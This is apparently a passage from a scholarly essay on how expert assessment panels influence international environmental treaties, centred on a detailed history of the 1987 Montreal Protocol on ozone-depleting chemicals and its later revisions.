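This reply is weaker for climate. An early Clinton administration analysis of Kyoto estimated that it would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the total cost per household at $2,700. Sunstein thinks the second figure was wildly inflated, but it received wide publicity. Those who supply an estimate have less influence when opponents can commission another, and a government that dislikes a treaty can pick the number that suits it. A panel's estimates should therefore matter most when rivals cannot easily produce their own and when the true figures are close to the point where a country would change its mind. On ozone, the American figures were so far past that point that the experts did not need to be precise.

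## Two views about the panels themselves: that design decides, and that assessment is bargaining

Researchers who study the panels disagree about why governments, when they can choose among rival estimates, accept one panel's findings and ignore another's. On the design view, it depends on who takes part in a panel, which questions they ask and how they reach agreement. On the bargaining view, governments and their allies negotiate over the science much as they negotiate over the treaty, and no design can keep politics out.

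### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Clark and colleagues expected a scientific assessment's influence to depend on its credibility. After a first round of case studies, they concluded that an assessment also has to seem salient and legitimate to the people who might use it. Officials find an assessment salient if it bears on a decision they have to make, credible if they think it technically sound, and legitimate if they think its process was fair and took account of their concerns.

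*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives examples of panels that fell short. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that hardly interested the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved. Credibility is harder for officials to judge, because most of them can't check an atmospheric model. They go by who took part, whether the organisation has been right before, and whether interests seem to have determined the result.

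All three are judgements that users make, so the same report can seem credible to one government and suspect to another. Users are also more likely to trust an assessment that others already trust.

The central claim is that an assessment will fail if it falls below a threshold on any one of the three qualities, however well it does on the other two, so excellent science cannot make up for a process that half the governments think unfair. Clark and colleagues call the qualities necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a panel may have all three and still be sidelined.

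### What the rules do

*Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) connects these judgements to rules about participation, framing and scope. Participation is the easiest to see, since a government can count its own nationals on the author list. Framing is how the experts describe the problem. A climate report that ranks countries by this year's emissions draws attention to fast-growing economies, while one that adds up emissions since 1850 draws attention to the countries that industrialised first. Scope determines what the panel leaves out. A panel barred from discussing costs will seem less salient to a finance ministry.

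A rule that raises one quality often lowers another. Cash and colleagues list many such tensions, along with cases where the qualities rise together.

| Choice | What it can raise | What it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Officials help set the questions | Salience and legitimacy | Credibility, if the science looks politically biased |
| Scientists work apart from officials | Credibility | Salience, and legitimacy among those kept out |
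| Experts from more countries take part | Legitimacy, and credibility if they bring missing knowledge | Salience for the original users, if the subject shifts |

How much to involve governments is the hardest of these choices. A delegate who helped shape a report will find it difficult to call the process unfair, but a sceptic at home can say that diplomats wrote the science. The organisers of the US National Assessment of Climate Change partly avoided the problem by separating the stages. They brought regional groups together to say what they needed to know, then left the analysis to a more select set of experts. Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for the right balance.

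### What the case studies covered

The book by Clark and colleagues contains nine case studies. Three bear directly on international negotiations: Wendy Torrance on climate assessments up to the 1990s, Aarti Gupta on the biosafety protocol of 2000, and Noelle Eckley Selin on long-lasting toxic chemicals. Three concern national responses in India and in Central and Eastern Europe. The rest are about local decisions by coastal planners in Maine and Hawaii, farmers in Zimbabwe and users of an American aquifer. Cash and colleagues drew on a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and comparative research on water in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries.

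The water case shows how the mechanism is supposed to work. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and local managers had to decide how to slow the depletion of the aquifer. They told the modellers which options to test, such as a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat. Federal scientists built the models and had them peer-reviewed, and technicians from the local water district measured the wells. The district manager and a county farm adviser acted as go-betweens and answered to both local people and state bodies. In Texas, several water districts were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no such links to scientists and lacked evidence that would convince their voters.

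Forecasts of El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall, offer a similar comparison. From 1994, a centre serving the US-affiliated Pacific islands included local rainfall and stream data in its forecasts and asked water managers what they wanted to know. Southern Africa had no equivalent centre, and an institute based in New York struggled to fill the gap as a foreign organisation.

These comparisons make it plausible that go-betweens matter, but they are less helpful for understanding treaties, because a farmer who ignores a good forecast loses a harvest, while a government that ignores a good assessment may gain if other states pay for the cuts. Some work within the project also offers rival explanations. Torrance largely attributed the influence of the 1985 Villach report, which earlier climate assessments had lacked, to changes in the surrounding politics, and VanDeveer made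 a similar argument about acid rain.

### Knowledge as something to bargain with

Karen Litfin's work on ozone is the best-known alternative to Haas's account of the same talks. Her *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives the leading role to "knowledge brokers", who carry research into policy debates. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, Litfin sees knowledge and power as acting on each other and treats framing and interpretation as central. Haas attributes experts' influence to their agreement, while Litfin attributes brokers' influence to their choices about how to present what is known, which other participants in the talks also make.

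How negotiators frame a problem can favour one policy even if nobody misstates a fact. Suppose the air holds 1,000 units of a gas, 10 of them break down each year, and factories release 50. A negotiator who describes the problem as growing emissions can offer a freeze at 50 as a solution. One who describes it as the amount in the air will point out that a freeze still adds 40 units in the first year, and that stopping the rise would take an 80 per cent cut. An industry that could accept a freeze would prefer the first description.

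This need not make brokers cynical or weak. According to the publisher's description of the book, a small group of experts without conventional political or economic resources persuaded most of the world's nations, partly by getting policymakers to think in terms of generations. Haas would agree with much of this strong claim for the power of ideas.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, goes further than Litfin by examining the boundary between science and politics. Cash and colleagues quote her remark that scientists "have to impose their own boundaries between science and policy" to support their authority. Politicians also have an interest in the boundary, since their claim to decide rests on having been elected. But scientists who want to be useful have to cross it, so people keep renegotiating where it lies. Political arrangements help determine which questions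 count as scientific, and the answers then give some institutions more authority than others.

Clark and colleagues also say that an influential assessment depends on the "coproduction of knowledge", but they use the term differently from Jasanoff. They mean bringing users into the work, which organisers can choose to do. In Jasanoff's sense, all science is co-produced with the political order around it, including the science of panels that never speak to a politician.

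### Why more science can deepen a dispute

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that having a lot of evidence often aggravates these disputes. Nature is so complicated that many disciplines can study it well and reach findings that favour different policies, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". Without distorting the science, someone who wants emission cuts can cite climate models in which warming makes extreme weather worse, while someone who wants better building and land-use rules can cite research that attributes growing storm losses to more people and property in dangerous places.

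Sarewitz also thinks that a scientist's discipline can act like a conflict of interest that nobody can remove. In 2001 the ecologists Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported that genes from genetically modified maize had reached native varieties in Mexico, where the modified crop was banned. Scientists who engineered plants attacked the laboratory methods, and one called the paper "trash". Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread in the wild, agreed that the paper's second half was weak but thought the first half was well supported. Sarewitz saw the quarrel as partly between people who value control over single organisms and people who worry about how whole ecosystems will react.

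The most telling of his cases is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed American store for nuclear waste, where safety depends on how fast water moves through the rock. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for the site and wanted the project to go ahead, sponsored research that for more than a decade put the rate at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Outside critics pushed the department to dig a tunnel, and 300 metres down researchers found traces of fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, a sign that water had got there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the fallout measurement gave inconsistent results, so the range stayed wide.

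Sarewitz concludes that uncertainty tends to grow with the political stakes, because more interests and disciplines join in and each looks for faults. If so, a government that asks a panel to settle a heated dispute is likely to get more to argue about. Arguing about the science also lets both sides avoid saying what they want. Sarewitz's example is genetically modified food, which World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict only on the basis of scientific risk assessment. Yet in many European countries a majority said they would not buy it even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. Many of their concerns, such as the motives of large companies and the future of farming, fall outside a debate about risk.

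Opponents of regulation can use the same way of thinking. Demeritt (2006) quotes the American senator James Inhofe, who called climate change a hoax and promised in the same speech to base decisions on "sound science". The social scientist Silke Beck and the geographer Mike Hulme have applied related arguments to the IPCC. Beck has criticised the linear model, which assumes that experts first establish the facts and policy then follows. This model encourages opponents of a policy to attack the science, because the science is supposed to determine the policy. Hulme argued in *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009) that people differ over risk, fairness and development, so a firmer scientific consensus about the atmosphere will not resolve their disagreements.

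Many people answer by pointing to ozone. *Ozone and climate governance (2018)* disputes the lesson they draw from it, questioning whether science drives policy and whether governments need a unified assessment that speaks with "one voice". Sarewitz accepts that ozone is the most obvious success but attributes it to several pieces of luck that coincided. There was one main chemical culprit, diplomats were receptive before the main scientific questions were settled, and DuPont had alternatives to sell.

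### Can anyone judge the three qualities in advance?

An obvious weakness of the design view is that when a panel fails, a researcher can always find some quality that fell below its threshold. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds differ between issues and shift over time, and that their point "is not where the thresholds are, but simply that they exist". If a threshold can be located only after a panel has failed, it explains very little about the failure.

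The way the theory developed makes this worse. The researchers arrived at the three qualities after the first round of cases, and the authors then went back to look for those qualities in their cases. Clark and colleagues are open about this and left testing the theory to others.

Their reply is that the rules are visible before the outcome. Anyone can check in advance whether a panel has outside reviewers, how many of its authors come from each region, and whether the report will arrive before the decision. Researchers could also test the view at fairly low cost by asking officials in twenty countries how relevant, sound and fair they think a panel is, recording the answers, and waiting for the outcome.

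Visible signs of fairness can mislead, though. The shortage of developing-country experts at the ozone science panel's review meeting looks like a serious legitimacy problem, yet every UN member state has joined the protocol. A defender of the theory can reply that the parties choose the questions and endorse the co-chairs, which may be enough for legitimacy. But anyone judging by the head count alone would have predicted trouble, so its defenders need to specify beforehand which signs of fairness matter to whom.

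A panel that influenced states even though they thought it unfair or irrelevant would be direct evidence against the theory, which holds that all three qualities are necessary. Looking for such a case would be more informative than studying another panel that failed.

### Can one panel be more reliable than another?

The bargaining view has the opposite problem. If politics shapes all assessment, it is unclear why anyone should trust the IPCC more than a report paid for by a coal company.

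Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, deny that this follows. That people produce knowledge under social conditions does not mean there is no reality for them to get wrong. They think scientists should be open about how provisional their advice is, and they criticise Sarewitz for wanting to separate facts from values after showing that nobody can. Sarewitz had proposed a "quiet period" in gridlocked disputes, during which anyone making a scientific claim in a public forum would also have to declare their values and interests.

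Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, answered that most scientists have neither the time nor the incentive for such a discussion, and that it would not lead to action. In their view, contested issues move forward when one side gains enough power to impose its policy, or when somebody finds an option that leaves both sides better off. This suggests that a panel that studies substitutes might achieve more than one that measures the damage again.

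Sarewitz's own evidence offers a better way to tell a good panel from a bad one than either reply does. He grants that some research is simply poor, and his account of Yucca Mountain only makes sense if people learned something about the rock from the tunnel. The early estimates came from a group with similar goals and one sponsor, and they were precise and probably wrong. Estimates from people with different interests were vaguer and probably closer to the truth. So the bargaining view can still rank panels, because those whose members had reason to check each other deserve more trust, and a narrow range from a uniform group is not a sign of quality. Dimitrov's finding that political power does not easily explain the state of knowledge is also consistent with such a ranking.

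Sarewitz's link between stakes and uncertainty holds up less well. One of his examples is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than two decades, and he cites researchers who attribute this to negotiation among modellers in a politically heated field. Estimates from outside the IPCC were wider, which he attributes to the larger number of participants. If politics can explain both a range that stays the same and one that grows, it is hard to see what would count against the idea. In 2021, when the political stakes were higher than ever, the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. If controversy increases uncertainty, the range should have widened.

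### Panels that governments approve and panels they do not

The two views lead to different expectations about government approval. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while the International AI Safety Report's writers decide its final text themselves.

On the design view, having governments approve a panel's text makes it more salient and legitimate but may make it less credible. Delegates who have argued over a sentence know what it means, and their governments can hardly reject it later. People who were not in the room may trust the text less, and disputes over IPCC wording give them reasons to doubt it. A panel that approves its own text should finish sooner and have an easier time convincing scientists, but governments with no part in the process will find the result easy to ignore. The design view therefore predicts that, among states with similar interests,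 those that helped choose the questions or had respected experts on the panel should respond more than those that did neither.

On the bargaining view, an approved text shows what governments were willing to tolerate. Governments will find it hard to disown findings they agreed to, but few of those findings will surprise them, and delegates will fight over the lines that could burden their governments. If governments no longer approved the text, they would argue instead about who appoints the members, which subjects are off limits, and what official standing the report gets. A state that disliked the findings could also sponsor a rival panel.

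Researchers can check these expectations against what governments did. If states support or oppose a panel according to how much they stand to lose from its findings, and changing the panel's rules makes no difference, the bargaining view is right about what matters most. If a government with much to lose rejects findings from a panel it considers unfair, then accepts the same findings from one it considers fair, the panel's design had some influence.

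## Did the science move governments to the 1987 ozone treaty?

Haas attributes much of the ozone treaty to scientists, Sunstein to American self-interest and Sarewitz largely to luck. Each can find support because, at about the same time in the mid-1980s, the scientific evidence grew, American chemical firms softened their opposition, and an environmental group sued the US government. The order of events can't settle the argument, but it does rule out the popular story that scientists proved CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and governments then acted.

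### A convention without controls

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in June 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Over the next decade researchers found CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted quantities, along with the key chlorine compound, according to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), a history by the treaty's own panels. Forecasts of ozone loss were less consistent. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected a loss of 11 to 16 per cent over a century, but it lowered that to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1983, as Pielke notes in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (2026).

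In 1977, before scientists had a firm estimate of ozone loss, Congress ordered EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in October 1980 EPA proposed a freeze on CFC production. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency, the agency did not pursue the proposal.

Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, explain that EPA could not just drop its proposal to regulate CFCs, because withdrawing it would have required evidence, open to review in court, that CFCs were harmless. Some of the agency's own scientists also objected. In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA for failing to act. Lee Thomas, who took over the agency early in 1985, agreed to negotiate. In the settlement that December, EPA promised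 more research, a series of workshops and support for international action.

On 22 March 1985, delegates in Vienna finished a framework convention on the ozone layer. It committed governments to cooperate but did not limit any chemical. A British minister told Parliament a few days later that the delegates had also agreed to keep working towards a protocol on CFCs (Hansard, 1985). Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the conference that the danger seemed far off and was "of unknown proportions", in a speech reprinted in UNEP's *Facing a Distant Threat*.

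Two months later, in May 1985, three British scientists reported that spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The report came after the lawsuit and the Vienna Convention, so it cannot have caused either.

### The assessments and the American position

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that about 150 scientists of various nationalities spent more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (Benedick, 2005). NASA led the work with the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and others, and the report ran to nearly 1,100 pages. A UNEP committee of scientists agreed on a short policy summary in August 1986, and UNEP sent it to the negotiators that December (UNEP, 1986).

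In September 1986, before formal talks on a protocol began in December, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international limits. Benedick thinks the firms recognised a growing scientific consensus, but they also had a commercial reason. If EPA was likely to regulate them anyway, a treaty would put their European rivals under the same rules.

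The State Department and EPA wanted a freeze followed by a phase-down of up to 95 per cent. At the December session, governments broadly agreed that they needed some international controls, according to the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987). They disagreed on which chemicals to cover, how deep the cuts should be and when they should start. Benedick recalls that the European Community relied on data from a few large companies, and that his team once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, the French CFC producer.

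### Würzburg, April 1987

By the spring the negotiators had a draft, but they had not agreed on most of its numbers. It proposed a freeze at 1986 levels, then a cut of between 10 and 50 per cent. The Americans had circulated an EPA analysis of how different cuts would affect the ozone layer, but it came from one simplified model, and other delegations could not tell whether it was reliable. UNEP therefore asked modellers to run identical scenarios and compare the results. Seven experts met in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April: four Americans, a Belgian, a Briton and a Norwegian. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) contains their report.

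The simplified model ran all nine scenarios, and four fuller models ran some of them as a check. Most of the models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no difference between the tropics and the poles, but the Norwegian model also represented latitude. The forecasts of ozone loss agreed within a factor of two. If developed countries froze the two main CFCs with 80 per cent compliance, the losses by 2050 ranged from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent. If the whole world froze its emissions of the main CFCs and halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers), the loss stayed under 2 per cent.

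Most of the gap between those results came from assumptions about behaviour. The experts called the choice of scenario the largest single uncertainty. EPA, which had written the scenarios, assumed that developing countries' use per person would grow quickly, to as much as two and a half times the current world average. On that assumption, world emissions of CFC-12 would rise from about 500 million kilograms in 1990 to more than 800 million in 2050, even if every developed country halved its use. The experts noted that the results depended heavily on a disputed estimate of how much developing countries already used. They asked for simpler scenarios, including a pair that set the developing countries' share in 1985 at 25 per cent and at 10 per cent. UNEP circulated the results on 24 April, three days before the next session.

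The experts also acknowledged that agreement between the models proved little. The models all treated the chemistry in much the same way, so one missing reaction could make them all wrong. "No model has yet been adequately validated against the real atmosphere," they wrote.

The Würzburg meeting probably mattered most because delegations that disliked cuts could no longer dismiss the forecast as the product of one American model. The experts also found that controlling only the two main CFCs would let chlorine keep building up, because use of a third, CFC-113, was growing fast. That strengthened the case for controlling more chemicals. But the 50 per cent cut was already in the draft before the meeting, and no one attended from Japan or the Soviet Union, two of the governments that most opposed strict controls.

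At the Geneva session of 27 to 30 April, Tolba gathered the heads of a few delegations in a small group. The group's non-binding draft contained a freeze, a 20 per cent cut two years later and a further 30 per cent cut, according to a State Department memo from the following week. The memo is in the collection of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. Another State Department memo in the same collection gives most of the credit for other countries' changes of position to the department, the US Information Agency and Lee Thomas. The department had good reason to praise American diplomacy, so this memo is only weak evidence against Würzburg having moved governments, and it is no evidence in favour.

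### Reagan's week in June

Just as other governments came closer to the American position, the Reagan administration nearly abandoned it. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group of officials who opposed the second cut and wanted to reopen the scientific question. Benedick recalls opponents claiming that people could deal with the problem by wearing cowboy hats and sunglasses. A cabinet council met on 20 May but "failed to resolve deep agency divisions", according to Benedick's memo *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987).

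The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) traces the dispute through the declassified papers. Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and EPA supported and rejected Hodel's. The formal instructions that the White House (1987) issued on 25 June still described the chemicals only as "believed capable of future depletion of stratospheric ozone".

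No published record explains why Reagan backed the treaty. Benedick credits Secretary of State George Shultz, who intervened behind the scenes. The Archive also credits a cost-benefit study by Reagan's economic advisers and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives. Some scholars wonder whether Reagan's own operations for skin cancer in 1985 and 1987 played a part. The State Department also argued that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force EPA to regulate American firms alone, an argument that could persuade even someone who doubted the science.

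The economists are the best-documented case of evidence changing minds inside the administration. According to the talking points for the June meeting, they were "initially skeptical" and supported a strong treaty only after examining the data.

### How a model result became law

On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the protocol in Montreal. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) freezes consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cuts it to 20 per cent below those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998. For three halons, it requires only a freeze, from 1992. Developing countries that use little of these chemicals may delay each step by ten years.

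To set one limit for several gases, the negotiators needed a way to add them up. They used the ozone-depleting potential, which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of a gas destroys, divided by the amount a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. The value depends on a molecule's weight, how many chlorine or bromine atoms it carries, how long it survives and where in the stratosphere it breaks up. No one can measure it directly, so modellers calculate it. At Würzburg, two models gave CFC-113 values of 0.84 and 0.78, and the treaty uses 0.8. For halon-1301 they gave 8 and 11.4, and the treaty uses 10.

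Under Article 3, a country multiplies the tonnage of each gas by its potential and adds up the results. Imagine a country with this consumption in 1986:

| Gas | Kilotonnes | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| CFC-12 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| CFC-113 | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Total | 105 | | 100 |

The treaty limits a country's total CFC use, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. A country whose weighted total was 100 kilotonnes in 1986, including 50 from CFC-11 and 20 from CFC-113, must cut to 80 from 1993 and 50 from 1998. It can reach 80 by giving up CFC-113 or by cutting CFC-12 by 20 kilotonnes. It can reach 50 by giving up only CFC-11, which would suit a country whose electronics firms clean circuit boards with CFC-113. Different ways of meeting the same limit have roughly the same effect on ozone, so the treaty leaves the choice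 to governments and firms.

Scientists supplied the weights for comparing how much each gas depletes ozone, but governments decided which gases could be traded against each other, and they did not allow trade-offs between CFCs and halons. Otherwise, a country that gave up one kilotonne of halon-1301 could have used ten more kilotonnes of CFC-11. Halons put out fires in aircraft cockpits, as the American who negotiated the control measures recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history project on diplomacy, and Reagan's instructions asked only for a freeze on them.

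### What scientists had agreed by September 1987

By then scientists widely agreed that CFCs were reaching the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there, and that continued growth in their use would eventually thin the ozone layer. They also agreed that recovery would take decades or longer because the gases last so long. They had not established that any loss had begun outside Antarctica. Benedick told the senators that thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful decline over the middle latitudes, and that the few ground-level readings of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease.

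The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was also unsettled. A British scientific report of August 1987 said that "the cause is not yet known" and that the hole might come from a natural change in air circulation or from chlorine and bromine. Both statements appear in the transcript of the McDonald's libel trial in London, where lawyers read the report out in 1994 (McSpotlight 1994).

Benedick says that most scientists treated the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the models and might have a natural cause. The documents largely support this. The Würzburg experts didn't mention Antarctica, although they warned that "unexpected and unexplained changes" might occur and that the treaty might need a way to respond quickly. Pielke and Betsill found that in December 1987 EPA was still assuming, for its proposed rule, that the hole was unrelated to CFCs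 or halons.

Rowland saw it differently. "The hole changed everything," he told a reporter when governments adopted the treaty (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, Los Angeles Times). He thought it had convinced governments that there was a problem. This does not really contradict Benedick, because modellers could leave the hole out of their forecasts while it worried ministers, voters and chemical executives. If so, the hole influenced politics before any panel had explained it.

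### Six months later

While negotiators finished their work in Montreal, an international team was flying instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole on a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane. About two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal ozone loss yet. Models had not predicted the hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions turn chlorine into a form that attacks ozone.

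In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. According to *Chemistry and the Environment*, this was the first broad scientific consensus that ozone had declined over much of the globe by more than natural variation could explain.

The loss was already present in old data, but earlier studies had missed it. They had averaged the whole year and given more weight to summer readings, which vary less. Neil Harris, then Rowland's doctoral student, did much of the new analysis and describes it in the American Institute of Physics' *Neil Harris* (2009), an oral history interview. He looked at each month separately and found that the decline was concentrated in winter. The panel also had to decide which instruments to trust. NASA's scientists arrived confident in their satellite record, but after a colleague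 explained in detail how he had calibrated the ground instruments, they went back to check and found that part of the satellite instrument had degraded.

DuPont's reaction is the clearest sign in this history that an assessment changed someone's behaviour. According to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked the company in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused in early March. Three weeks later, with the panel's findings now public, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Its patents and substitutes had not changed in those three weeks. Mack McFarland, DuPont's science adviser on CFCs, had worked on the crucial chapter, so the company had little need to take the result on trust. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that Lee Thomas also called for a complete phase-out that September, going beyond the treaty for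 the first time.

### The dispute over the consensus story

In 2025 the Federal Judicial Center, which trains American judges, published a new edition of its manual on scientific evidence with the National Academies. A chapter called "How Science Works" uses ozone as an example of research leading to consensus, and consensus to action. Pielke objects that governments acted while forecasts of ozone loss were falling and experts disagreed. The chapter also dates the discovery of the ozone hole to eight years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, when the actual gap was eleven years.

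Pielke also thinks the chapter treats industry only as an obstacle. DuPont had identified a replacement refrigerant by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980, and the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". In Pielke's account, substitutes brought environmental groups, governments and firms together, which science alone would not have done.

Pielke is right about the dates and that nobody had firm evidence of global ozone losses when governments signed, but he uses "consensus" too broadly. In 1987 experts disagreed about the ozone hole and about how much CFC the world would use, yet they broadly agreed on what a given amount would do. Benedick's testimony relies on the same distinction when he calls the theories "unproven" but says that governments could not have settled their differences without first accepting the same data and analysis.

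The falling estimates are also harder to interpret than they look. The National Academy's lowest estimate, 2 to 4 per cent over a century, is close to the Würzburg result for a true worldwide freeze, under 2 per cent by 2050. The forecasts that alarmed people in 1987 assumed growing use. American regulation stalled in the early 1980s, when the estimates were lowest. The change of president surely mattered more, but the timing fits the idea that assessments can slow regulation as well as advance it.

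Pielke and Michele Betsill's 1997 paper explains the American position better than consensus or patents do. The 1977 law set a standard of proof that the science already met, so the remaining uncertainty counted against EPA instead of excusing inaction. That explains why the agency had to act, but not why the United States asked for a 95 per cent cut or why it accepted 50.

Haas's account best explains the treaty's content and the agencies that pushed for it. Scientists raised the issue, supplied the list of chemicals and their weights, and convinced officials at EPA and the State Department, who then held out against much of the cabinet. The interest-based view better explains the conduct of European producers, American industry's acceptance of limits in 1986 and the trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty. Neither explains the 50 per cent figure very well. No model identified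 it as a safe level, and the first American proposal went much further. It looks like a bargain between governments that wanted a near phase-out and governments that wanted a freeze.

### What the archives could still show

Much of the American record is now public, including a compilation on ozone in the series described in the State Department's *Focus of Research and Principles of Selection for Foreign Relations, 1981–1989*. The important gap is the week of 18 to 24 June 1987. A note of what Shultz or the chief of staff told Reagan would show whether they argued from the forecasts, the cost of controls, the lawsuit or the embarrassment of reversing in public. They may well have used all four arguments, in which case the order and emphasis would matter.

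European papers would tell us more about influence, because the European governments had further to move. Researchers would need the instructions that Britain, France and the European Commission gave their delegates before and after 10 April 1987. If those instructions softened before the Geneva session, and officials cited the model comparison as the reason, Haas would have strong evidence for the least certain part of his argument. But a change in committee membership could also explain the shift. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas notes that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers first drew up the Community's position. That committee could support stricter controls once Britain was no longer on it, although Britain could still block them in the full group. If the instructions changed only when the committee's membership did, the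 change in membership mattered more than the models.

DuPont's internal papers from 1986 would show whether managers accepted limits because of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* or because they expected American rules and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The papers from March 1988 are likely to be easier to interpret, because by then the treaty existed and the substitutes were in development. If directors cited the Trends Panel when they reversed their refusal, little else could explain the change.

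## How the Montreal Protocol panels shaped its later cuts

The governments that agreed in 1987 to halve CFC use also agreed on a way to revise that decision. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires a review every four years, starting in 1990. The parties must convene panels of experts at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report.

Article 2 lets governments turn a review into law through an adjustment. They must seek consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

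### From Helsinki to London and Copenhagen

The parties first met in Helsinki in May 1989 and set up four panels, including separate ones for technology and economics. Those two merged in 1990 into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The original terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, made the reports due ten months before the second meeting, held in London in June 1990. The experts therefore had less than four months, but they had to cover only what was new since 1987.

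The technology panel's task was to "explore all options to phasing out" the controlled chemicals, although the protocol then required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons. The parties were evidently considering a phase-out before the panels started work. The economists' tasks included estimating how finance and technology transfer would affect the cost of reducing CFC use. A working group of governments, rather than the panels, then combined the four reports and drafted recommendations.

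UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects* (1999), the panels' own history, lists their findings alongside the parties' decisions. Before the London meeting, scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole, and the technology experts had found ways to clean electronics without CFC-113. In London the parties agreed to phase out CFCs and halons by 2000. They also added two other chlorine compounds, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to the protocol and created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

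Over the next two years scientists found that ozone was also thinning over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres in spring and summer. The environmental panel estimated that a lasting 10 per cent loss of ozone would raise cases of non-melanoma skin cancer by 26 per cent. The technology panel reported that substitutes would allow a near-complete phase-out of CFCs between 1995 and 1997. At Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end date for CFCs forward to 1996.

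| At the end of | 1987 schedule | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1994 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

*Permitted CFC use in developed countries, as a percentage of 1986 use.*

The panels tracked progress by the total amount of chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere, giving bromine more weight because it destroys more ozone per atom. They projected that the London decisions would sharply slow the growth of this total, but that growth would speed up again after 2040. Copenhagen was the first agreement under which they projected that the total would peak. In 1998 the science panel reported that the total in the lower atmosphere had peaked in about 1994, as the panel had forecast, and that its 1994 forecasts of ozone loss had been too high.

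The panels' findings did not necessarily cause the decisions that followed, and the people who compiled this history had served on the panels. The panels can hardly take credit for the goal of a phase-out, which DuPont and the head of EPA had both backed in 1988, before the panels existed. The panels' influence is easier to see in the details. The Copenhagen date for phasing out CFCs falls in the middle of the range that the technology panel had called feasible. At Copenhagen the parties also agreed to their first controls on the pesticide methyl bromide, after the science panel had identified it as a significant threat to ozone. But many multinational companies were giving up these chemicals much faster than the treaty required, so the new dates may partly have followed the market.

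### Engineers from industry

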